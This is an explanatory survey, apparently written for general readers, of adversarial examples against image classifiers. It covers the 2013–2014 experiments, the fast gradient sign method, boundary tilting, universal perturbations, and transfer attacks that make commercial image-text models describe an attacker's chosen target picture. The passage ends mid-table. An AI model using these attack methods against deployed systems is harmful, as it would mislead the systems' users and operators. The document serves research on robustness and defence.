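# Image classifiers trained on labelled examples: why small alterations fool them and why training on altered copies is no guarantee

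## How a classifier learns from labelled pictures, and what a guarantee would have to say

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through pictures that people have already labelled. Such networks have matched human accuracy on small photographs of animals and vehicles for years. But researchers have known since 2013 that they can change a correctly classified photograph so slightly that nobody would notice, and get a different label. A picture altered in this way, by searching for a change that makes the classifier wrong, is called an *adversarial example*.

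The usual remedy is to add altered copies to the training pictures. How much this can help depends on what quantity training reduces and on what it means for a classifier to be robust. This section explains both using a photograph of a cat, 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high.

### The cat as a list of numbers

A pixel in a colour picture is three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The cat picture therefore consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset widely used in this field, stores its pictures in this form. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each entry as one number for the label, followed by 1,024 red values row by row, then the green ones, then the blue. The dataset holds 60,000 such pictures in ten classes (aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

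The other dataset that comes up often is ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. The commonly used version has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), ImageNet's makers collected candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid people online to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. They checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 wrong labels.

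The cat picture can be treated as a point. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, the picture's 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Every possible picture of this size is a point in that space. There are 256^3072 of them, roughly a 1 followed by 7,398 zeros, and nearly all look like static.

### Scores, loss and training

A network is a function from those 3,072 numbers to ten scores, one per class. Its answer for a picture x, written f(x), is the class with the highest score. As Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) describe in *A decade of adversarial examples*, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer of units. Training changes only the weights and constants.

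Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on a single example, called the *loss*. Suppose the network gives the cat a score of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes (the scores are invented). The scores are usually turned into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total. That gives 54.6 for "cat", 20.1 for "dog" and 1 for each of the rest, 82.7 in all, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.66 and "dog" 0.24. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, here −ln 0.66, or about 0.42. If the network had given 4 to "dog" and 3 to "cat", the loss would have been 1.42. The loss approaches zero only as the probability of "cat" approaches one.

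Training looks for weights w that make the average loss over the N labelled examples small:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th picture, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. No one can solve this exactly for a large network. Instead, people take a batch of pictures, calculate for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, move all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat with the next batch. This can be very quick. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a network with just under two million weights in 3.29 seconds, with fewer than ten passes through the 50,000 training pictures.

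The 94% is *test accuracy*, the share of the 10,000 held-back pictures that the network classifies correctly. Test accuracy on unaltered pictures is also called *clean accuracy*. Jordan chose 94% partly because an earlier informal study had reported it as the human level, and reached 96% with a larger network and longer training. Because the network never trained on the test pictures, test accuracy is a fair estimate of how it will do on new pictures, provided they come from the same source as the training pictures. With 10,000 test pictures, the estimate is accurate to within about half a percentage point.

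That proviso about the source matters because the training loss is an average over 50,000 points and test accuracy is an average over 10,000 others, so neither gives direct information about the points immediately around the cat. The network's answer flips between "cat" and "dog" at a surface in the space of pictures where the two scores are equal. This surface is part of the network's *decision boundary*. The cat could be far from it or very close to it with the same loss of 0.42. A large lead for "cat" doesn't show that the surface is far away either. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an ordinary network can have a much larger lead at a picture than a network built for stability, yet lose it within a far shorter distance, because its scores change so steeply.

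### Training on altered copies

If the trouble is that training covers only the pictures themselves, the natural response is to cover some of their surroundings as well. Shift the cat two pixels to the left and it is still a cat, so one can put the shifted copy into the training set with the same label. This is *data augmentation*. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The geometry of invariant learning*, write it as a change to the average that training lowers. Let D be a probability distribution over alterations, and let g be an alteration that one draws from it. Then the aim becomes to make

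L_aug(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ E[ ℓ(w; g(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

small, where E stands for the average over all the alterations g that D can produce, weighted by how likely each one is. There are usually too many of them to work through, so in practice one draws a limited number per picture and averages over those. The result approximates the formula, and the more copies one draws the better the approximation.

Most of the common alterations are simple. Jordan's basic recipe mirrors a picture left to right half of the time and shifts it by up to two pixels in each direction, by adding a two-pixel border and then cutting out a random 32 by 32 window. There are 25 such windows, so with mirroring the cat picture turns into 50 slightly different training pictures. The more accurate version also blanks out a small square at random. For ImageNet, the classic method is to cut a random window of 224 by 224 pixels from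 a photograph of 256 by 256. *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (2013) shows with a photograph of a cat that if one first trims the photograph to a square around the animal, no window will ever contain the tail or both ears, so it is better to cut from the full picture. Another method, which dates back at least to 1992, is to add random noise to every pixel value.

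Augmentation improves accuracy, which its critics rarely dispute. In Krizhevsky's early baseline for CIFAR-10, it cut the share of wrong answers on the test pictures from 18% to 11%. It mainly makes up for a limited dataset. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) describes its purpose as better approximating the true average loss when the training pictures do not represent their source well enough. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures how many extra real pictures would bring the same gain. For some combinations of alterations, the fitted curve implied that no number of extra real pictures would match the accuracy reached with augmentation.

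The person training the network chooses D, and a bad choice does harm. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9 but keeps the label 6, and a cat shifted too far leaves the frame. Bouyahia and colleagues derive a trade-off that fits common experience. Large alterations can make the network depend much less on the particular pictures it trained on, but they also make the training set less like the pictures it will later classify. Very small alterations preserve that likeness but do little to reduce the dependence, so moderate alterations tend to work best.

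Even with a good D, L_aug is still an average, so a network can make it small by correctly classifying nearly all the altered copies of the cat.

### How big a change

To talk about all the alterations of a picture, one has to state which. The case that researchers have studied most is the *perturbation*, in which one adds a small number, positive or negative, to each of the 3,072 pixel values. Write δ for the list of added numbers, so that the altered cat is x + δ. There are two common ways to measure the size of δ:

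- the *l-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the *l2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in other words ordinary straight-line distance in the space of pictures.

The *perturbation set* Δ contains every δ whose size is at most a chosen number ε, the *budget*. Researchers generally rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and on CIFAR-10 a common budget in the l-infinity norm is ε = 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses this budget.

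The two norms can rank the same alterations differently. If every value in the cat picture changes by the full 8 steps, the l-infinity norm is 8/255, or 0.031, and the l2 norm is about 1.74. If a single value changes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, the l2 norm is only 1, but the l-infinity norm is also 1, about 32 times the budget. A budget therefore means little unless its norm is specified.

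Neither norm is much use for a shift. Moving the cat by one pixel changes the number in almost every position, and the change can be large along a sharp edge, such as where a dark ear meets a bright wall. The shift may therefore be very large in either norm, though a person would hardly see it. Shifts need their own set of alterations. Below, Δ stands for whatever set of alterations someone specifies.

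### Three claims about the same cat

"This classifier is robust to small changes" can mean at least three things. Let x be the picture of the cat, y its correct label, and Δ a stated set of allowed changes.

A classifier f is **right on average** if it almost always answers correctly when an alteration g is drawn at random from Δ. In symbols, P[ f(g(x)) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ, where P is the probability over the random draw and ρ is a small tolerance such as 0.01.

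The network is **unbroken by a given search** on a picture x if a particular procedure A searches Δ for an alteration that makes the network wrong, but the network still correctly labels the best result A finds, A(x), so f(A(x)) = y.

**Right throughout the set.** f(g(x)) = y for every g in Δ.

If the network is right throughout the set, it is right on average, and no search within the set can find an error. The reverse does not hold, as an invented example shows. Suppose the cat picture is cropped from the middle of a larger photograph, and Δ consists of 1,000 slightly different positions for the frame, 40 from left to right and 25 from top to bottom, spaced a tenth of a pixel apart. At 999 positions the network labels the picture "cat", with a loss of 0.05, and at the remaining one it labels it "dog", with a loss of 3.

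The network is right at 999 of the 1,000 positions, so its error rate of 0.1% is well within a tolerance of 1%. The average loss over all the positions is 0.053, and fixing the one failure would lower it to 0.050. But lowering the loss by 0.003 at each of the other 999 positions would reduce the average just as much without fixing the failure. Augmentation with random shifts therefore does very little to steer training towards the fix.

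Whether a search finds the bad position in this example depends on the method. Robey and colleagues drew 100 random alterations of each test picture to measure average behaviour, and that many random draws would miss the bad position about nine times out of ten. Another search might start at one position and keep moving towards higher loss. This works well if the loss rises gradually on the way to the failure, but here the loss is flat everywhere except at the bad position, so it would not show which way to move. Even if a search misses the bad position, its existence makes the claim that the network is right throughout the set false.

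With 1,000 positions, we can try them all. Pixel perturbations are too numerous for that. A budget of 8/255 allows each of the picture's 3,072 values up to 17 options, so the number of possible altered versions of the cat picture has about 3,780 digits.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, use the same distinction for real shifts. They measure how often a random shift leaves a network's answer unchanged, and how often even the worst shift in the set leaves it unchanged. The second figure can never be higher than the first. For pixel perturbations, the first can be close to 100% while the second is close to zero. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on randomly perturbed copies with a budget of 8/255. It was right on 94% of unaltered test pictures and 91% of randomly perturbed ones, but on only about 1% when a search chose the perturbation. A network trained without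 the noise had almost exactly the same results. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with random noise. It kept 99.12% of its correct answers under noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, but its accuracy was 0.0% under the strongest search they ran.

The share of test pictures that a network still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget is its *robust accuracy*. This is evidence about the search claim, but it gives only an upper limit for the claim about the whole set, since a better search may find failures that the first one missed. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which someone proposes a defence and shows that it withstands the known attacks, and then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it. The same applies to *adversarial training*, which replaces the random alteration in the augmentation formula with the most damaging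 one a search can find.

The average claim can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk of error to stay below some threshold. For a camera that shakes a little, one bad frame position in a thousand may be acceptable. This argument holds only if the shaking is random in roughly the way D assumes. It fails if someone picks the position on purpose, or if a single error would do too much harm.

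A *robustness guarantee* is a proof of the claim about the whole set. It has to name the set, including the norm and the budget where these apply, and hold for the actual network in use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that one valid counterexample inside the stated radius contradicts the guarantee, whereas it would barely change an average. The lack of a proof does not show that a failure exists. Brau and colleagues stress that a network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it, and that a simple classifier may have exact proofs that cover only tiny changes.

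The available methods of proof establish that the answer stays the same, f(g(x)) = f(x), which is weaker than establishing that it is correct, f(g(x)) = y. If the network takes the unaltered cat for a dog, a valid guarantee may show that it will go on answering "dog" for every alteration in the set. Researchers who report guarantees for a whole test set therefore count only the pictures that the network also classifies correctly.

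## Changes too small to see: the experiments of 2013 and 2014

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at Google and New York University, tested an assumption that earlier arguments about neural networks had left unstated. People hoped that a network would recognise an object from a new viewpoint, even though such a picture can be far from every training picture in pixel values. They took it for granted that the network would correctly label pictures very close to a training picture. The paper described this as a smoothness assumption, that every altered copy within some small distance of a training picture still gets a high probability for the correct label.

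They tested it with a search. Take a picture x and pick a wrong label t. The task is to find the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network answer t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Solving this exactly is too hard for a large network, so the group minimised a sum of two terms instead:

c‖δ‖ + ℓ(w; x + δ, t)

The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is the ordinary training loss calculated for the wrong label t, so it shrinks as the network's probability for t rises. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the group looked for a value that gave a small change and still made the network output t. The procedure is like training, except that it adjusts the pixel values and keeps the weights fixed.

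The search succeeded for every picture and every network the group tried. The best-known examples come from AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The group took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and altered each one until AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in a pixel's range. The original and altered photographs look the same. The choice of "ostrich" matters because few photographs are borderline cases for that label, whereas any disturbance might change the label of a photograph that falls between two breeds of dog.

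Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. The limit for the first layer is 2.75, and the limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to roughly 790,000. A limit this high allows for adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist, whereas a low one would have ruled them out.

### The same pictures fool other networks

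The group then tested whether a picture altered to fool one network also fools others. They used MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and split its 60,000 training pictures into two halves to train three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different numbers of units. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the second half. All three got about 2% of the unaltered test digits wrong. The table gives their error rates on test digits altered to fool one of them, first with the smallest changes that worked (about 0.06 per pixel) and then with the same changes enlarged to 0.1.

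| Digits altered to fool | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| A, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 27% | 50% | 100% |

This carrying over of altered pictures from one network to another is called *transfer*, and it is evidence against the most obvious explanation, overfitting. A network overfits when it adapts to accidents of the particular pictures in its training set, which might bend the decision boundary near each picture in a haphazard way. Because A and C learned from different pictures, their bends should be unrelated, and a change that exploits a bend in A should do no more harm to C than random noise of the same size, which left all the error rates below 3%. Between networks trained on different halves of the data, however, the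 changes did two to four times as much harm as noise, and at the enlarged size eight to eighteen times as much. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that networks that misclassify the same altered picture also often agree on the wrong label, which is even harder to attribute to accident.

Both halves of MNIST come from the same source, so transfer between them can't rule out peculiarities that the whole dataset shares. When the changes were kept at their original size, more than nine in ten of the altered digits failed to fool a network trained on the other half. This may be partly because the search stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary could run almost parallel but slightly further out, which would fit the finding that enlarged changes fooled the second network much more often.

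Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation, but they guessed that adversarial examples might be spread through the space of pictures like the rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes. This would explain how a network can do well on test pictures and still fail on slightly altered copies of nearly all of them. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a pattern, or why separately trained networks would share it.

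### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite. They argued that networks fail because they respond too simply to small changes in the input, behaving much like a weighted sum.

Start with a classifier that really is a weighted sum. It has one weight for each of the n pixel values, and its score for a picture is w·x, which means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on up to wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score to

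w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. To raise the score as far as possible, one adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which is written δ = ε·sign(w). Every one of the n terms now pushes in the same direction. If the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by

ε × m × n

The largest change to any pixel value is still only ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixel values.

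A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let the average weight be 0.01, and let each value change by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary picture file can store. Then the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the lead of "cat" over "dog", and the lead was 1 as in the earlier example of a network's scores, "cat" is now behind by 4.9. The odds between the two labels have shifted by a factor of about 365. (With signs chosen at random, most of the contributions would cancel.)

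Deep networks aren't weighted sums. But their designers build them from parts that are linear over long stretches, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore guessed that near any given picture the loss rises roughly like a straight slope, and that the same trick would work with the slope in place of the weights. The slope is the gradient ∇ₓℓ, a list with one number per pixel value that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

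δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(w; x, y))

The fast gradient sign method of 2014 needs only one gradient calculation per picture, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation. If a network's outputs changed erratically close to its training pictures, a single step in a straight line should rarely fool it.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered test digits wrong. A maxout network, a type of deep network then among the best, got 89.4% wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a maxout network got 87.15% wrong. These changes are visible. A step of 0.25 turns white paper noticeably grey, though people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 step applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The paper demonstrates an invisible change on only one image, an ImageNet photograph that the network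 GoogLeNet labelled differently after a change of ε = 0.007.

### What the explanation accounts for

The linear account explains several findings that the comparison with rational numbers leaves puzzling. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that simple linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. Goodfellow and colleagues also altered one digit along the fast gradient sign direction, varying ε. The scores changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers covered a long, unbroken range of its values. If failures lie in broad regions like this, a change that fools one network has a fair chance of fooling another, because it only needs to be roughly right.

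The group suggested that networks agree on the wrong label because they all resemble the linear classifier that the same task would produce. To test this, they altered digits to fool a maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers, a linear one and a radial basis function network. The units of a radial basis function network respond only close to particular points, so they behave very differently from a weighted sum. When the linear classifier and the maxout network both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the radial basis function network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The group concluded that linear behaviour explains a significant share of the transferred mistakes.

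They also tried averaging the outputs of twelve networks, in case the networks' individual errors would cancel out. The average was still wrong on 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve networks, and on 87.9% of digits altered to fool only one. The second figure is more informative because eleven of the twelve networks played no part in choosing those alterations.

### Boundary tilting

The product ε × m × n measures how much the alteration changes the classifier's score, but not how large the original score was. Tanay and Griffin (2016) based their main objection on this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If a picture has more pixel values, w·δ grows, but so does w·x, and the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, about fifty times as many values, and trained a linear classifier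 on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and making either one misclassify 99% of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the higher resolution had not made the classifier easier to fool.

They also showed that linearity isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a problem on which a linear classifier has none. Each picture's left half is random noise, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. Moving a picture towards the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further visibly turns it into a genuine member of the other class.

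Tanay and Griffin also did not think that the failures of linear classifiers on MNIST were much like those of deep networks on photographs. The changes that fool a linear classifier are large and look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted, while those that fool GoogLeNet are faint and look like static.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures fill only a thin part of the space of all pictures. The boundary has to separate cats from dogs within that part, but training puts little constraint on where it goes outside. Suppose, as an invented example in two dimensions, that cats lie near −1 and dogs near +1 in a direction u, and that all the pictures lie within a few thousandths of zero in another direction v. A classifier that answers "dog" when u is positive has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a typical cat. If it instead answers "dog" when u + 100v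 is positive, its answers on real pictures and its test accuracy stay the same, because 100v is at most a few tenths for those pictures. But the boundary is now tilted so that it passes close to the data, and a change of just over 0.01 in the direction v takes a typical cat across it.

Tanay and Griffin proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. In one of their examples, the pictures' standard deviation is a thousand times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle along the flat direction changes the classifier's answer for only 0.2% of the pictures. They also found that the amount of tilt depends on *regularisation*, a training penalty that discourages a classifier from adapting too closely to its examples. With a weak penalty, training tilted the boundary along flat directions to fit a few more pictures, and the strongest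 adversarial examples appeared. The 2013 experiments show a similar pattern. When Szegedy and colleagues raised this penalty on a linear MNIST classifier from very low to extremely high, the average change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the error rate on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

This makes overfitting part of the cause again, but it also makes transfer harder to explain. The two halves of a dataset will vary little along much the same directions. But if two networks, each trained on one half, tilt their boundaries only to fit accidents in their own half, there is no obvious reason for the boundaries to tilt the same way. They might if those directions also carry a little real information about the label, a possibility later experiments tested directly. Tanay and Griffin's proofs and measurements concern linear classifiers, so they show that tilting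 can produce adversarial examples but not how much it contributes to them in deep networks.

Later work kept parts of both accounts. The gradient is still the main tool for finding adversarial examples, usually in many small steps rather than one. The point that many tiny changes add up when they line up has held, but the claim that high dimension and linearity are enough by themselves has held up less well. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) takes up the idea of tilting and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along directions in which the data vary little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) includes another suggestion, that training stops moving the boundary away from a picture once the network classifies it correctly, which can leave the picture close to the boundary. Trusov and colleagues also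 point to work on simplified problems in which stability requires far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. They do not choose among these hypotheses, but suspect that training fails to supply knowledge that people have about pictures.

### One change for most pictures

If the direction of a change matters more than the exact picture, a single change might work on many pictures at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They used 10,000 ImageNet training photographs to build a single, barely visible perturbation that changed no pixel value by more than 10 of the 255 steps. Then they added it to all 50,000 validation photographs, which they had not used to build it. It changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks they used. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 photographs,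 or one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels.

These perturbations also transfer to other networks. One that the group computed for a network called VGG-19 changed more than half of the answers of each of the other five, and the lowest share of answers changed for any pair of networks was 39.2%.

To find out why, they calculated the shortest route from each of many photographs to the decision boundary. Most of these routes lay close to a small set of shared directions, whereas they would have pointed all over the space if the boundary ran in unrelated directions around different photographs. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed the label of 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for a random change of the same size in the whole space.

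This fits the linear account in one respect. In a classifier with two classes and a straight boundary, the shortest routes to the boundary are all parallel, so one perturbation pushes every picture the same way. It would change the label "cat" to "dog" but leave pictures already labelled "dog" as they were. Similarly, GoogLeNet gave most of the altered photographs one of a few dominant labels.

### Current image-text models

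The networks of 2013 and 2014 chose from a fixed list of labels. Many current systems are multimodal models, which take a picture and a question or instruction and answer in ordinary language. They usually contain a separate network, the vision encoder, that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model. A common vision encoder is CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

A universal perturbation can still mislead such encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes single perturbations for CLIP that also work on other pictures, models, kinds of data and tasks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP to find perturbations that make various other models assign many pictures to a label chosen in advance. It reports that image search services and image-text models are also susceptible.

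An attacker with full access to a model can destroy its performance with small changes to pictures. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an openly available model with a CLIP encoder, on four sets of questions about pictures. It answered 54.6% correctly on average. With changes limited to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, one attack reduced this to 12.5%, and a stronger combination of attacks reduced it to zero. With an encoder trained on adversarial examples, the model still answered 25.9% correctly under the stronger attack.

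Malik and colleagues also found that adding random noise to altered pictures shifted the encoder's output much more than adding it to ordinary pictures did. The output moved back towards its values for the unaltered original. Both results are what one would expect from the tilting account. The altered pictures seem to sit in unstable places just outside the region that real pictures fill.

Companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so an outsider has to rely on transfer from open ones, which is harder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports strong transfer between open image-text models but weaker results on commercial ones under its default settings. Two teams got much better results in October 2026. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with pictures altered so that open models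 would treat them as similar to a chosen target picture. In up to 93% of cases the commercial model described the target, although the team had sent it no queries while preparing the pictures.

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models, reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They used five open models to alter 1,000 pictures, then asked each commercial model for a short description of each picture. An attack counted as a success if another language model rated this description as similar enough to a description of the target picture. The table compares their method with the better of two earlier ones on the same pictures.

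| Model | Best earlier method | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The limit on the alterations was 16/255, sixteen times the single step in the worked sum above, so a careful viewer may notice a faint texture in some of the pictures. But the task was harder than causing any mistake at all, since the model had to describe one particular wrong scene. Lenient judging is unlikely to explain the results, because two older methods scored below 1% on slightly earlier commercial models under the same rules. Testing GPT-5.6 Luna with only the two earlier methods in the table would have given a failure rate of 25%, less than half the rate with the better search.

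## Cats and aeroplanes: why random noise misses the changes that matter

Drawing changes at random is the weakest way to search for a damaging one. Training on noisy copies also draws changes at random, so if random noise rarely produces a damaging change, the network rarely gets a chance to learn from one. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared random changes with chosen ones on the same pictures and found that the random changes were almost never damaging.

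They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a separate small network for each pair. One network, for example, only had to tell cats from aeroplanes. They moved each correctly classified picture along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 distances up to an l2 norm of 5, and chose the shortest move that flipped the answer. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was two, five or ten times the length of that move. In 3,072 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so nearly every draw had close to the full length. Noise counted as successful if even one of the 2,000 draws flipped the answer. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 photographs.

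| Test pictures | Cats and aeroplanes | Median of nine other pairs | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when unaltered | 95.20% | 95.80% | 70.8% | 66.52% |
| Flipped by the chosen perturbation | 86.08% | 89.96% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Flipped by noise twice as large | 0.06% | 0.17% | almost none | almost none |
| Flipped by noise five times as large | 4.58% | 2.57% | almost none | almost none |
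| Flipped by noise ten times as large | 32.15% | 40.57% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The noise rows cover only pictures for which the chosen perturbation could change the classifier's answer. Even when some draws of noise also changed the answer, most usually didn't. For one cat, 83 of the 2,000 draws at ten times the size changed the answer, and for one aeroplane only 4 did, although a person can barely make out the cat or the aeroplane under that much noise.

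Some of the chosen perturbations were visible. For cats and aeroplanes, their average l2 norm was 1.21. Spread evenly, that would change each value by less than 6 of the 255 steps, but the largest change to a single value averaged about 33 steps.

Szegedy and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2013, using handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still got 51% of them right. It got none right when the changes were chosen to fool it, though these averaged only about 0.06 per pixel. With random noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the chosen changes, two small networks misclassified only 4% to 5% of the digits.

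### One direction among 3,072

If the decision boundary near a picture is flat and lies at a distance d, only the part of a movement that points straight at the boundary brings the picture closer to it. We can choose the axes so that one of them points in that direction. A random direction is a list of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. Since no axis is special, each square is 1/n on average, so the component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√n.

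For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and √n is 55.4. Noise of length 5d therefore moves the picture only about 5d/55.4, or 0.09d, towards the boundary or away from it. To cross, the component would have to be 11 times its typical size. Sutton and colleagues prove that for noise drawn from a ball of radius R, the chance of crossing is at most

½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2)

With R = 5d this is ½ × 0.96^1536, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, which is less than one in 10²⁷.

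The same cancellation occurs in the weighted sum from the linear explanation. If the weights are equal in size and the changes have random signs, the score typically moves by about 0.015 (5.9/√150,528) instead of 5.9.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the √n rule to boundaries that curve only slightly. It also covers the case where someone draws m directions at random and then searches freely among their combinations. A perturbation found this way has to be only about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one that changes the label. For a CIFAR-10 picture, searching among combinations of 31 random directions, 1% of the total, reduces the factor from 55 for purely random noise to about 10.

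The measured rates are far higher than the flat calculation allows. If the chance per draw were 3 × 10⁻²⁸, 2,000 draws would almost certainly flip nothing, but 2,000 draws of noise of length 5d flipped 4.58% of the vulnerable cats and aeroplanes. Real boundaries curve. Noise of length 5d moves a picture almost 5d sideways, and over that distance the boundary may bend towards it. If the boundary is only 0.3d away where the noise lands, the noise's component towards it needs to be only 3.3 times its typical size, and the chance rises to about one in 2,000. The boundary may also be closer than d to the original picture, because the search followed a single gradient direction and could have missed a nearer part.

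The general pattern still fits, since noise did much less damage on ImageNet, where pictures have 49 times as many values. Sutton and colleagues also show that the effect depends on a gap between the pictures and the boundary. In a simplified problem with two classes that touch, most pictures in high dimensions lie so close to the boundary that even the tiny part of the noise that points towards it can push them across. Random tests then find failures at a rate that does not fall to zero as n grows, though even a small gap is enough for such tests to miss them.

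### Training with noise

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tried training maxout networks on noisy copies of MNIST images, then tested them with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25. Networks trained without altered copies had an error rate of 89.4%. Training on copies with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel gave 86.2%, and adding a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25 gave 90.4%. Training on copies altered by the fast gradient sign method lowered the error rate to 17.9%. All these copies stayed within the same limit per pixel, so the choice of signs made the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that random noise has an average effect of zero on any weighted sum, so a noisy copy is often no harder to classify than the original and sometimes easier.

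Sutton and colleagues repeated the test with their CIFAR-10 pairs, drawing fresh noise every time the network saw a picture. The table gives medians over the nine pairs other than cats and aeroplanes, calculated from their results for each pair.

| Largest noise per pixel value | Correct when unaltered | Flipped by the chosen perturbation | Mean l2 norm of that perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.83 |
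| 0.1 | 94.75% | 95.30% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.80% | 97.98% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 84.00% | 97.13% | 1.05 |

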